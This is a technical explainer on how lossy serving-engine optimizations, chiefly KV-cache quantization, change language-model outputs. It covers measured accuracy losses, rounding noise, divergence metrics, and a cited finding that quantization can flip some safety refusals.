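# Lossy runtime optimizations in language model serving: KV-cache quantization, approximate attention, context extension and relaxed speculative decoding

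## What does serving software change when the weights stay the same?

A large language model's output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and on the software that runs them, called a serving engine. Widely used engines include vLLM, SGLang and TensorRT-LLM. Because they serve many users at once on expensive hardware, operators try to make them faster and cheaper, and some of the methods they use change the model's output. The engine may store intermediate results in fewer bits, skip parts of a long prompt, process prompts longer than those the model was trained on, or accept guesses from a smaller model. None of these methods changes the weights, so two companies can offer the same model under the same name and still give users different answers.

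The baseline for measuring such a change is the reference configuration, in which the same weights run with full attention, a 16-bit cache, unmodified position encoding and no relaxed acceptance of guesses. Understanding these terms requires some idea of how a model produces text.

### How a model produces text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are short pieces of text. A common word is usually one token and a rare word several. Given the text so far, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, called the next-token distribution. Almost all the probability falls on "Paris" after "The capital of France is", but it spreads over a dozen candidates after "My favourite colour is". The engine picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A 500-token answer takes 500 steps,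 each of which depends on every token picked before it.

Choosing a token from the model's probabilities is called sampling. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Random sampling draws a token in proportion to its probability, usually after a setting called temperature has sharpened or flattened the distribution. A temperature of zero amounts to greedy decoding. A small change in the probabilities affects greedy decoding only if it changes which token is most probable, but it always shifts the odds slightly under random sampling.

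The model passes text through a stack of layers, and in each layer an operation called attention brings in information from earlier tokens. For every token, the layer computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the key of each earlier token, converts the results into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. The formula is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where d is the length of a key. A layer runs several of these comparisons in parallel, called heads.

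A model refuses a request by this same procedure. Developers add this behaviour through further training on written examples and graded answers, which changes the next-token probabilities. Many of those changes are at the very start of the reply. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports how two chat models of the time responded to 330 harmful instructions. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and a Gemma 7B model opened with "I am unable" in 96.7%. The paper also reports that the base version of Llama-2-7B, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, but 2.1% of the time when its reply had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot".

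Those are old models, and newer ones often write out a long stretch of reasoning before they answer. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *First Token Matters* that two such reasoning models nearly always open with a word like "Okay" or "Alright", even in replies that end in a refusal. So the first word is no longer a reliable sign of what follows, but it still has a large influence on it. When Yang and colleagues forced a single safety-related token into first position, an 8-billion-parameter model answered 4.5% of harmful prompts, down from 37.4%.

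### The KV cache and its size

The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so an engine can compute them once and store them in the KV cache. A first pass over the prompt, called prefill, fills the cache, and each generated token then adds one entry. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language model design, describes this as using more memory to save computation. He points out that every active conversation needs its own cache, even though all users share one copy of the weights.

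The size of the cache follows from the model's dimensions. AWS's *KV Cache Quantization*, a design document for Amazon's own AI chips, gives the formula:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per number

The 2 stands for one key and one value. KV heads are the heads that store their own keys and values, which in many models are fewer than the heads that compute queries. Take Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta that researchers use constantly as a test subject. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 32 layers, 8 KV heads, and a width of 4,096 split over 32 attention heads, which makes 128 numbers per head. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per number:

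2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes, or 128 KiB per token

At the model's maximum context length of 131,072 tokens, the cache takes 16 GiB, or 8 GiB in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format. The weights, eight billion numbers at two bytes each, take about 15 GiB, so without FP8 a single full-length conversation needs more memory than the model. A graphics processor (GPU) with 80 GB of memory could hold the weights and about four such conversations, or about eight with the cache in FP8, not counting working space.

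Sebastian Raschka calculates that the KV cache grows by 144 KiB per token in Qwen3 8B, but by only 68.6 KiB in the much larger DeepSeek V3 and about 9.6 KiB in DeepSeek V4-Pro, counting only the part of V4-Pro's cache that keeps growing. The DeepSeek caches are smaller because they store a compressed form of the keys and values. DeepSeek trained the weights to work with this design, so it is part of the model rather than a serving-time change. It weakens the case for compressing the cache further, at least for models built this way.

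The KV cache takes up time as well as memory, because the engine must read the retained cache again for each new token. With a long context, this reading takes up much of the decoding step. SemiAnalysis, a firm that benchmarks AI hardware, adds in its glossary entry *KV cache quantization* that with many simultaneous users, the cache exhausts memory, not the weights. *The State of FP8 KV-Cache and Attention Quantization in vLLM*, by Kübler, Kurtić and colleagues, reports tests of Llama-3.1-8B on one H100 GPU. Switching to FP8 cut the extra time that each cached token adds to a decoding step to 54% of its 16-bit value. With eight simultaneous requests of about 20,000 input tokens each, the GPU produced 14.9% more output per second. An operator can make the switch with one command-line setting, without retraining or new hardware.

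### Lossless and lossy methods

A lossless optimization leaves the next-token distribution unchanged, apart from floating-point rounding. Paged attention, for example, stores the cache in small blocks to waste less memory, but attention still reads the same keys and values. Speculative decoding can also be lossless. A faster draft model proposes several tokens, and the target model (the one the user asked for) checks them all in one pass. Under a checking rule called strict acceptance, the output follows the target model's distribution exactly. vLLM's documentation page *Speculative Decoding* describes the method as theoretically lossless "up to the precision limits of hardware numerics".

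A lossy optimization changes the next-token distribution by design. One of the four families, context extension, concerns position encoding. Most current models use RoPE (rotary position embedding), which encodes a token's position by rotating its query and key through an angle that grows with the position.

| Family | What the engine does | What the operator gains | Lossless counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
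| KV-cache quantization | Stores keys and values in 8 bits or fewer | Memory, and faster reading of the cache | 16-bit cache |
| Sparse attention and cache eviction | Reads only some earlier tokens, or deletes some for good | Faster steps; with eviction, memory as well | Full attention |
| Context extension | Rescales RoPE's rotations to fit longer texts | Prompts beyond the trained length | None beyond that length |
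| Relaxed speculative decoding | Keeps draft tokens that strict acceptance would sometimes reject | Fewer runs of the target model | Strict acceptance |

A lossy optimization can cause a small or large change, and the change can be an improvement. An 8-bit cache and a 2-bit cache are both lossy, but the 8-bit cache may be hard to tell from the reference configuration in ordinary use. Past the trained length, a model with rescaled positions may well do better than the same model without them.

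### Rounding and the noise floor

The definition of "lossless" allows for rounding differences, but these can change a model's answer. Computers hold numbers to a limited precision, so the sum of several numbers can depend on the order in which they are added. In standard floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes to 0, whereas 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes to 0.1. In many GPU routines, the order of addition depends on the batch size, which is the number of requests processed together. A user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is.

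*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test in which a large Qwen model received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, where in principle every reply should be the same. The model produced 80 different texts. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens, then diverged at Feynman's birthplace, which 992 replies gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With routines that add numbers in the same order at any batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. These routines are slower. In a separate timing test on a smaller model, an improved version of them took 42 seconds to do work that vLLM's default setting finished in 26.

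*MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) compared greedy runs at different batch sizes, counting only steps where the two runs had produced the same tokens so far. The chosen token changed on 0.48% of steps for Llama-3.1-8B on a set of mathematics problems, and on 0.3% to 1.3% of steps across five models and three benchmarks. These token flips happen where two candidates nearly tie. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) recorded 62 flips in 32,640 steps of a very small Qwen model, all among the 4.3% of steps where the top two logits were within 0.05 of each other.

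Even rates this low affect a large share of complete answers. In one of Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's experiments, 53.8% of a small model's answers to grade-school mathematics problems changed in at least one place when the batch size went from 1 to 32. Benchmark scores also vary. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models with greedy decoding under twelve combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. On AIME'24, a mathematics competition, the standard deviation of accuracy in the common 16-bit format BF16 was 9.15 percentage points for one reasoning model and 1.92 points for Llama-3.1-8B. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so 9.15 points is fewer than three problems. On a 500-problem set, Llama's standard deviation was still 0.94 points. A one-point drop after switching on an optimization, measured from one greedy run with it and one without,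 is therefore not evidence that the optimization reduced accuracy.

A comparison needs a noise floor, which is the difference between the reference configuration and itself when only batch size or hardware varies. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measure the batch part by running each text alone twice, to confirm that identical runs give the same results, and then running it in a batch. Their model showed no batch effect with texts of 512 tokens, but at 384 tokens and a batch size of 8, more than half of all steps showed some disturbance, because the GPU library used different routines for the two lengths. Testing only at 512 tokens would therefore have suggested a noise floor of zero. Published flip rates mean little without the text length and batch size.

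### Measuring the distance between two configurations

Suppose the reference configuration gives three candidate tokens probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and the optimized one gives them 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV = ½ Σ |p − q| = ½ (0.05 + 0.03 + 0.02) = 0.05

Total variation distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. If the distance between two configurations is 0.05 and both draw their tokens using the same random numbers, matched as well as possible, they pick different tokens with probability 0.05. Speculative decoding relies on the same fact, since strict acceptance keeps a draft token with probability one minus the total variation distance between the draft and target models.

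Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the more common figure in published comparisons. It is the average, under the reference distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

KL = Σ p log(p / q)

In the example, the KL divergence is about 0.005 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. KL is zero for identical distributions and has no upper limit. For small changes, it grows with the square of the shift, so halving the change halves the total variation but cuts the KL to a quarter. A tiny KL can therefore make a change seem smaller than it is.

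Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, tested whether KL divergence or total variation better predicts how many tokens change. The experiment covered 802 altered copies of 19 open models, most with compressed weights and some with compressed caches. Each copy and its original were given the same preceding text at every step, and Felicio counted the steps at which the most probable token changed. The share of such steps was close to the average total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05. By contrast, the factor linking the square root of KL to that share varied fourfold across models and texts. In 11% of comparisons between compressors measured on different models and texts, KL was lower for the compressor that changed more tokens. The same happened with total variation in 1% of comparisons. Total variation is therefore the better number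 to report for predicting how many tokens will change, but most reports give KL.

### How small differences add up

An answer is a chain of steps, and a small distance at each can become a large one over the whole. Suppose that, for any text so far, the two configurations differ by at most 0.001 in total variation. Matched draws then agree at each step with probability at least 0.999. They agree through all 500 steps of an answer with probability at least 0.999⁵⁰⁰, which is about 0.61. So the two outputs can differ with probability up to

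1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

At 5,000 tokens, a modest length for a reasoning model, the limit is above 99%.

The same 39% caps the change in the probability of any property of the output, such as whether it contains a refusal or whether its final number is correct. This bound is very weak, and the actual change is often far smaller. Suppose each step is a choice between two tokens, at 50–50 in the reference configuration and 50.1–49.9 in the optimized one. Runs matched step by step would still diverge about 39% of the time over 500 steps. But KL adds up across steps, here to 500 × 0.000002 = 0.001 nats, and by Pinsker's inequality, total variation is at most the square root of half the KL. The probability of any property of the answer can therefore change by at most about 2 percentage points. The change reaches the full 39 points when, for instance, every step shifts 0.001 of probability to a token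 that the reference configuration would never produce, and any such token ruins the answer.

Two outputs can differ in wording but not in meaning. "Queens, New York" and "New York City" both correctly say where Feynman was born, and two proofs can reach the same result in different words. But one changed token can also be a wrong digit in the middle of a calculation. The bound counts any difference between two strings, so it treats all of these cases alike.

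### Averages and decisive tokens

Averaging over tokens creates the opposite problem, because a small average can hide a serious change. Suppose the reference configuration starts its answer to a harmful request with "I", leading to "I cannot", with probability 0.9, and with "Sure" with probability 0.1. The optimized configuration gives each a probability of 0.5 and matches the reference exactly at the other 499 steps. The total variation is 0.4 at the first step but averages 0.0008 over the answer. The average KL is about 0.0007 nats, below the range of 0.001 to 0.25 that Felicio gives for weight quantization at 5 to 8 bits. By either average the optimization is very faithful, but with random sampling the chance of a refusal has dropped from roughly 90% to 50%. Greedy decoding is even more sensitive to small changes, since the model still refuses if "I" has a probability of 0.51 but not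 if it has 0.49.

Perplexity can stay level while many of a model's individual predictions change. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model assigns to the tokens of a fixed text, so a lower value means better prediction. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) points out that if an optimization raises some log-probabilities and lowers others by similar amounts, the average stays about the same. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, 2026) found that models stopped refusing some requests they had previously refused, even though perplexity stayed nearly flat.

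Changes to individual answers can similarly cancel out in benchmark accuracy, the share of test questions answered correctly. Dutta and colleagues compared six schemes for storing a model's weights in fewer bits, on seven benchmarks. Accuracy moved by 2% at most, while up to 13.6% of answers flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right. There are more ways to be wrong, but they explain that the two directions nearly balance because the model tends to choose wrong answers by a narrow margin. With one 4-bit scheme on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, 13.2% of the wrong answers to a general-knowledge test changed but only 5.0% of the right ones, and some of the changed wrong answers became correct. The flips may be harmless to a user who needs a good score on that test, but not to one who chose the model for how it handled particular cases.

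For refusals the natural remedy is to count them directly. "Refusal is a behavior, not a likelihood", as Xu and colleagues put it, and their main measure, which they call ConditionalFlip, is the refusal flip rate:

refusal flip rate = prompts refused in the reference configuration and answered in the optimized one ÷ prompts refused in the reference configuration

If the reference configuration refuses 400 of 500 harmful prompts and the optimized one answers 20 of those 400, the flip rate is 5%. The total number of refusals might not change, since the optimized configuration could refuse 20 other prompts that the reference answered. The flip rate excludes those new refusals, as well as new refusals of harmless requests, which need a separate count. Errors in classifying replies as refusals also affect the flip rate. Xu and colleagues used a classifier model that agreed with a second classifier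 on 93% of replies, so a flip rate of one or two percent may reflect classification errors. Like the other measures here, the flip rate has a noise floor, because a refusal that depends on a near-tie between candidate tokens can flip when the batch size changes, even without a lossy optimization.

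## How does storing the KV cache in fewer bits affect accuracy?

Quantizing a number means replacing it with the nearest value on a short list. A 16-bit format has 65,536 bit patterns, an 8-bit format has 256 and a 4-bit format has 16. Most current models lose little accuracy with an 8-bit KV cache, but a few stop working altogether. At 4 bits, accuracy depends on how well the listed values fit the numbers in the cache. At 3 bits, the losses on hard tasks have been large even with a careful method.

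### Scale, rounding and granularity

Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *KIVI*, give the usual recipe for integers. For a set of numbers X and a budget of B bits:

- zero point: z = min X
- scale: s = (max X − min X) / (2ᴮ − 1)
- stored code: c = round((x − z) / s)
- recovered number: x′ = c × s + z

The engine stores the codes together with s and z. The last line is dequantization, which turns a code back into an ordinary number. The result can differ from the original by up to half a step, or s/2.

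The step size depends on which numbers share a scale. In Llama-3.1-8B, each head's key for a token is a list of 128 numbers, and each position in that list is a channel. Suppose one channel runs from 0 to 40 across the tokens in the cache and another from 0 to 0.8. If they share a scale at 4 bits, a step is 40/15 = 2.67. A 30 in the first channel gets code 11 and comes back as 29.3. A 0.5 in the second channel gets code 0 and comes back as 0, as does every other value in that channel. If the second channel has its own scale, its steps are 0.8/15 = 0.053, and the 0.5 comes back as 0.48.

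Granularity is the choice of which numbers share a scale. A per-tensor scale covers all the keys in a layer, a per-token scale covers one token's key, and a per-channel scale covers one channel across many tokens. Engines can also divide any of these into smaller groups, such as 32 numbers each. Using more scales fits the numbers more closely but takes more memory. KIVI stores a 16-bit scale and a 16-bit zero point for each group of 32 numbers, which adds one bit per number. *Interface-Aware KV Cache Quantization for Dense On-Chip NVM in Long-Context LLM Decoding* (2026) therefore counts KIVI's nominal 4 bits as about 5.

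### FP8 and FP4

Integer codes are evenly spaced, while floating-point values are closer together near zero and further apart as they grow. FP8 has two versions, e4m3 and e5m2. The e4m3 version uses four bits for the exponent and three for the mantissa (the digits). Its neighbouring values are about 0.03 apart around 0.4 and 2 apart around 20, and its maximum is 448 on most hardware. The e5m2 version moves one bit from the mantissa to the exponent, which doubles the gaps and raises the maximum to 57,344. In the example above, either version would preserve the small channel even with a shared scale.

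FP4 can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives, so it needs many scales. In NVFP4, Nvidia's variant, each run of 16 channels in a token shares an 8-bit scale that maps the largest absolute value among them to 6. MXFP4 uses runs of 32 and restricts the scale to powers of two. Including scales, a 128-number key takes 256 bytes in BF16, 128 in FP8, 72 in NVFP4 and 68 in MXFP4 (Zhang 2026, *Fast 4-bit KV-Cache Decoding on Hopper GPUs*).

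### Why keys and values need different treatment

Liu and colleagues plotted the KV caches of two older models, Llama-2-13B and Falcon-7B. In the keys, the same few channels had very large magnitudes across tokens. The values had no such pattern.

One cause of these outliers in the Qwen2 family, which includes Qwen2.5, is a constant vector, called a bias, that each layer adds when it computes a key. In some channels the bias is much larger than the part of the key that depends on the token. Zhang found that in the first layer of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, the average key accounts for 98% of the keys' length. RoPE rotates the bias along with the rest of the key, but some channels rotate so slowly that the bias stays nearly the same from token to token. At full precision a constant bias does no harm, because it adds the same amount to every token's attention score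 and softmax depends only on the differences between scores. It causes problems only when the engine stores keys in few bits and has to use some of them to represent the bias.

Per-channel scales confine each outlier's effect to its own channel. Liu and colleagues tried all the combinations at 2 bits, simulating the rounding on Llama-2-13B. CoQA tests how well a model answers questions about a passage, and GSM8K contains grade-school math problems.

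| Cache, Llama-2-13B | CoQA (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 66.4 | 22.7 |
| 2-bit, keys and values per token | 52.9 | 4.6 |
| 2-bit, keys and values per channel | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| 2-bit, keys per token, values per channel | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 2-bit, keys per channel, values per token | 63.5 | 12.2 |
| As above, with recent tokens in 16 bits (KIVI) | 66.2 | 20.8 |

The values need per-token scales even though they have no outlier channels. When attention averages the values, most of the weight usually falls on a few tokens. With per-token scales, the error in an unimportant token stays in that token and gets almost no weight. Per-channel scales can let an unimportant token widen the quantization step for the tokens that matter. Liu and colleagues measured about 14 times more error in the attention output with per-channel scales for the values than with per-token scales.

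A per-channel scale also covers several tokens, so it can't be computed until they have all arrived. KIVI therefore keeps up to 128 recent tokens at full precision and quantizes them in groups. In the table, this full-precision window recovers most of the GSM8K accuracy lost to 2-bit storage. But even the 16-bit model solves fewer than a quarter of those problems, and the paper's long-text tests stop at 8,192 tokens, so these results are weak evidence about a modern model that reasons for tens of thousands of tokens.

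### Rotation and TurboQuant

Recent hardware is poorly suited to quantizing keys per channel. *BitDecoding-FP4* (Du, Ng and colleagues, 2026) explains that Nvidia's FP4 circuits multiply along the channels of a single token and apply one scale to each run of 16 or 32 channels. One outlier then sets the quantization step for every channel in its run, as the channel with a value of 40 did in the example.

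Rotation spreads the outlier across the vector's entries before rounding. Multiplying a query and a key by the same rotation matrix leaves their dot product unchanged, so the attention scores stay the same. A common choice is a Hadamard matrix, whose entries are all plus or minus the same constant and which takes little compute to apply. In four dimensions it can turn the key (8, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 4, 4, 4), which has the same length but a largest entry half the size. In 128 dimensions, a lone outlier shrinks about elevenfold. The llama.cpp project, which many people use to run models on their own computers, adopted rotation in April 2026. *llama : rotate activations for better quantization* (ggerganov, 2026) rotates the queries, keys and values, computes attention on the rotated versions and rotates the output back.

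*TurboQuant* (Zandieh, Daliri and colleagues, 2025) applies a random rotation, after which every channel of any vector follows nearly the same bell-shaped distribution. The method can therefore compute the best list of values to round to once, in advance, without data from the model. For a vector of length 1, the expected squared error is about 0.009 at 4 bits, 0.03 at 3 bits and 0.117 at 2 bits, so each bit removed multiplies the error by three or four. The paper also proves that no method can guarantee an error below 1/4ᵇ at b bits for every input, and that TurboQuant is within a factor of about 2.7 of this limit.

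Rounding to minimize squared error biases the dot products, so TurboQuant adds a correction that uses one bit per channel to reduce the leftover error. Results published under the name TurboQuant do not all come from the same algorithm, because the chipmaker AMD drops this correction in its production version and replaces the random rotation with a Hadamard rotation. AMD found the Hadamard rotation faster and more accurate.

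Rotation can also make things worse. Zhang added one technique at a time to a simulated 4-bit cache and measured the KL divergence from a 16-bit cache on 2,048-token stretches of Wikipedia text:

| Cache format (each 4-bit row adds to the one above) | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP4, one scale per tensor | 0.297 | 10.1 | 3.00 |
| One scale per 16 numbers (NVFP4) | 0.027 | 5.90 | 0.029 |
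| Keys rotated | 0.019 | 6.95 | 0.281 |
| First four tokens in 16 bits | 0.017 | 7.05 | 0.249 |
| Average key subtracted | 0.011 | 0.017 | 0.013 |
| First layer in 16 bits | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.010 |
| FP8, one scale per tensor | 0.004 | 3.86 | 0.004 |

Rotation cut the divergence by 30% on Llama but raised it almost tenfold on Qwen3. Qwen3's keys have a large mean, and rotation spreads it into every block, where it dominates the scale used for rounding. Subtracting the mean from every key before rounding solves the problem. This doesn't change the softmax output, because it shifts all of a query's scores by the same amount. The first few tokens are stored in 16 bits because they receive a large share of the attention in most layers.

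### Storing in few bits and computing in few bits

Two engines can store the same 8-bit cache and still compute attention differently. vLLM's documentation page *Quantized KV Cache* explains that with FlashAttention-3, a fast attention routine for Nvidia GPUs, the FP8 setting also converts the queries to FP8 and performs the attention operations in that format. TurboQuant in vLLM compresses only the stored keys and values and converts them back to BF16 before using them.

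Computing in the small format is faster because it avoids the conversion, but every extra quantized number is a source of error. Du and colleagues ran attention entirely in FP4 and found two problems that could not have been identified from the cache's bit width alone. Rounding the query caused 60% of the squared error in the attention scores, more than rounding the keys. Also, most attention weights are tiny on long reasoning texts, and for nearly 90% of blocks the scale rounded to zero, which removed those blocks' tokens from the average. Du and colleagues fixed the first problem by storing each query as the sum of two FP4 vectors and the second by rescaling the weights.

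### vLLM's FP8 study

Kübler and colleagues ran the broadest test of FP8 caches in vLLM, using e4m3 for both storage and attention. For long inputs, they used MRCR, which tests retrieval over long multi-turn conversations. For long outputs, they used competition mathematics (AIME25), a second mathematics set (MATH500), graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) and programming problems (LiveCodeBench). They used the sampling settings that the models' developers recommend and ran each test five or ten times, which averages out some of the noise between runs.

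They left every scale at 1.0, so vLLM converted each number to FP8 without rescaling it. The alternative is calibration, which sets the scales from sample data. Recovery in the table is the score with an FP8 cache divided by the score with a 16-bit cache.

| Model | Test | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | MRCR, up to 128k tokens | 97–98% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | MRCR, up to 256k tokens | 94–98% |
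| Same model on a newer B200 GPU | MRCR, up to 256k tokens | 93–96% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | MRCR, up to 1M tokens | about 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | Mathematics, science, code | 97% or more |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Mathematics, science, code | 99% or more |

The Qwen3 instruct model has ranges because it was run with two versions of the weights, and recovery was lower with the 16-bit weights. The 94% recovery with those weights corresponds to a drop from 45.8 to 43.1 in vLLM's later TurboQuant study, which reports that the two scores are within a standard deviation of each other. This is the weakest Hopper result in the table, and it may be partly noise.

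Kübler and colleagues regard their uncalibrated scores as a lower bound that calibration could raise. Calibration helped in *Why Gated DeltaNet Survives 4-Bit Quantization* (2026), which tested a 27-billion-parameter model with 4-bit weights. An uncalibrated FP8 cache raised the model's perplexity by 0.41 on 32,000-token texts, and calibrated scales removed 83% of that increase. Even without calibration, task scores changed no more than they varied between random seeds. Kübler and colleagues recommend calibration for models such as Kimi-K2.5, where they saw small drops at successive context lengths, whereas random noise would have produced some gains as well.

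### The Hopper accumulation fault

In the same study, an FP8 cache on Hopper GPUs (the generation that includes the H100) cut accuracy on a needle-in-a-haystack test from 91% to 13%. The test hides a sentence in a long text, here 128,000 tokens, and asks the model to find it. The loss came from the GPUs' FP8 arithmetic, not from storing the keys and values in fewer bits. Attention computes its output by adding up one term for every token in the context, and Hopper's FP8 circuits keep the running total at lower precision than documented. The resulting error is small over a few thousand terms, but over 100,000 it was large enough to cause the drop in accuracy.

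The fix moves partial sums into a true 32-bit register during the calculation, which brought accuracy back to 89%. It also slows down prefill, and for models with 256 numbers per head it makes FP8 prefill slower than BF16, so operators have a reason to switch it off. The FP8 option had been in vLLM for some time before these tests, and an operator who checked it on prompts of ordinary length would probably not have noticed the accuracy loss. The same setting gave very different results before and after a software update.

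### Models that collapse under FP8

The vLLM study did not include the Qwen2.5 family. Zhang found that vLLM's standard FP8 cache reduced Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on MATH-500 from 71.2% to 1.6%, without vLLM raising an error. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 0.5% on the first 200 problems, but 71.5% when vLLM kept the first layer's cache in 16 bits. A Llama model with the same reasoning training but no key bias scored 68.4% with a 16-bit cache and 67.0% with FP8, a difference within run-to-run noise.

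The cause is the bias described earlier. Suppose a channel's value is 205 plus a small amount, between −2 and 2, that varies from token to token. Near 205, e4m3 values are 16 apart, so every token's value rounds to 208 and the variation is lost. Floating point keeps small numbers accurate when the large ones are in other channels, but it can round away small differences between large numbers.

The 14-billion-parameter version of the same Qwen distillation was unaffected, so a model's family alone doesn't determine whether it is affected. These models also date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer Qwen models handled FP8 well in both Zhang's tests and vLLM's. But researchers still often study Qwen2.5-7B, the model in which Xu and colleagues saw FP8 caches in vLLM flip refusals.

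### vLLM's TurboQuant study

*A First Comprehensive Study of TurboQuant* (Kurtić, Goin and Marques, May 2026) tested the method on larger models and harder tasks than earlier work had. The TurboQuant paper had reported that Llama-3.1-8B scored 50.06 on LongBench, a set of long-text tasks, both with the full cache and with 3.5 bits per number. The new study used the same five benchmarks as the FP8 study and four models: Llama-3.3-70B, the instruct and thinking versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B, and MiniMax-M2.7 (over 200 billion parameters).

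| Cache | Keys / values | MRCR, Qwen3 instruct | Reasoning tests, Qwen3 thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 16 / 16 bits | 45.8 | baseline |
| FP8 | 8 / 8 | 43.1 | over 98% recovery |
| TurboQuant k8v4 | 8 / 4 | 43.0 | over 98% recovery |
| TurboQuant 4bit-nc | 4 / 4 | 42.3 | 96% recovery |
| TurboQuant k3v4-nc | 3 / 4 | 33.5 | drops of about 20 points |
| TurboQuant 3bit-nc | 3 / 3 | 31.2 | drops of about 20 points |

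At 4 bits, scores on most benchmarks fell by 1 to 4 points. At 3 bits, they fell by 20 points on AIME25 and LiveCodeBench but only about 4 points on the easier MATH500. MiniMax-M2.7, a larger model, lost less accuracy, but its scores still fell by up to about 8 points on the hard tests.

On MRCR, reducing the keys from 4 bits to 3 lowered the score by 8.8 points, and then reducing the values from 4 bits to 3 lowered it by another 2.3. AMD's engineers also found that keys are more sensitive than values. On Llama-3.3-70B, however, the variant with 3-bit values scored slightly higher than the one with 4-bit values, so the 2.3-point drop may be noise.

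The accuracy losses grow with length. For the Qwen3 instruct model, they were concentrated between 128,000 and 256,000 tokens. A longer context contains more passages whose slightly wrong scores might rank them above the right one. In long answers, small differences also add up from step to step.

TurboQuant was also slower, reaching only 66% to 80% of BF16 throughput because converting the cache back takes time. FP8 matched BF16 throughput. Kurtić and colleagues recommend FP8 as the default and the 4-bit variant only where memory is very limited.

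### Newer results at four bits

Later in 2026, accuracy at 4 bits depended on how carefully values were rounded. On Qwen3-4B-Thinking, Du and colleagues reported average scores across seven benchmarks of 67.7 with a 16-bit cache, 66.2 with FP8 and 59.2 with plain NVFP4. With their corrections to queries, keys and attention weights, NVFP4 reached 67.3. On GLM-4.7, which has 355 billion parameters, plain NVFP4 lost 5.6 points on MRCR and the corrected version lost 1.0.

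*SAW-INT4* (2026) reports that plain 4-bit integers also do badly, and it too uses rotation. Accuracy also depends on which layers an engine compresses. Rana, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *4-bit KV Caching in LMCache*, found that 4-bit TurboQuant scored within about a point of BF16 on MiniMax-M2.5 with the first two and last two layers left in 16 bits. Du and colleagues quantized every layer and measured a 5-point loss for TurboQuant on the far smaller Qwen3-4B.

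Easy benchmarks may not show these losses. SGLang's documentation gives scores for GPT-OSS-120B with an experimental FP4 cache. On GSM8K, the model scored 91.6% with a 16-bit cache and 91.5% with FP4. On AIME25, its score fell from 75.3% to 35.3%, a drop equivalent to 12 of the 30 problems. With an FP8 cache it scored 76.7% on AIME25, but that gain is less than half a problem, so it isn't evidence of an improvement.

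Zhang's 4-bit cache, with its full set of corrections, showed no significant accuracy loss on five models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, each run several times in vLLM. These tests could rule out only losses larger than about 3.5 points. Llama-3.1-8B still lost about 10 points in a simulated retrieval test at 120,000 tokens.

A format that is more accurate in simulation can be less accurate in a real serving engine. In Zhang's simulations on Llama-3.1-8B, FP8 stayed closer to the 16-bit cache than the corrected 4-bit format did, by both KL and perplexity. But inside vLLM, on longer texts, FP8 raised perplexity by 0.94%, while the 4-bit format raised it by 0.06%. A KL figure from a simulation may therefore not apply to the engine that serves users.

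The accuracy loss also depends on the model's design. DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K3 store keys and values in a compressed form, with 64 of the 576 channels reserved for position. *NVFP4-MLA* (2026) finds that most of the 4-bit error comes from those 64 channels. Adding a second 4-bit correction for them brought average accuracy to within 0.02 points of BF16 on both models. In *Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 with q8_0 and q4_0 KV cache*, localbench measured KL divergence for llama.cpp's 8-bit and 4-bit cache types. With the new rotation switched on, Gemma 4 was still sensitive to quantization, while Qwen 3.6 was not. localbench disputes the common belief that the 8-bit type is "practically lossless".

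A developer can also train a model to tolerate the rounding. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model whose later training used a 4-bit main cache, with FP8 for the layers that attend only to recent tokens, because those layers proved more sensitive. Serving such a model with a 16-bit cache would depart from the configuration its developer intended.

### What the engines do by default

vLLM and SGLang both leave the cache at the model's own precision, normally 16 bits, unless the operator asks for something smaller. If the operator asks for FP8 and supplies no calibrated scales, both use 1.0, which SGLang's documentation says "may cause accuracy issues".

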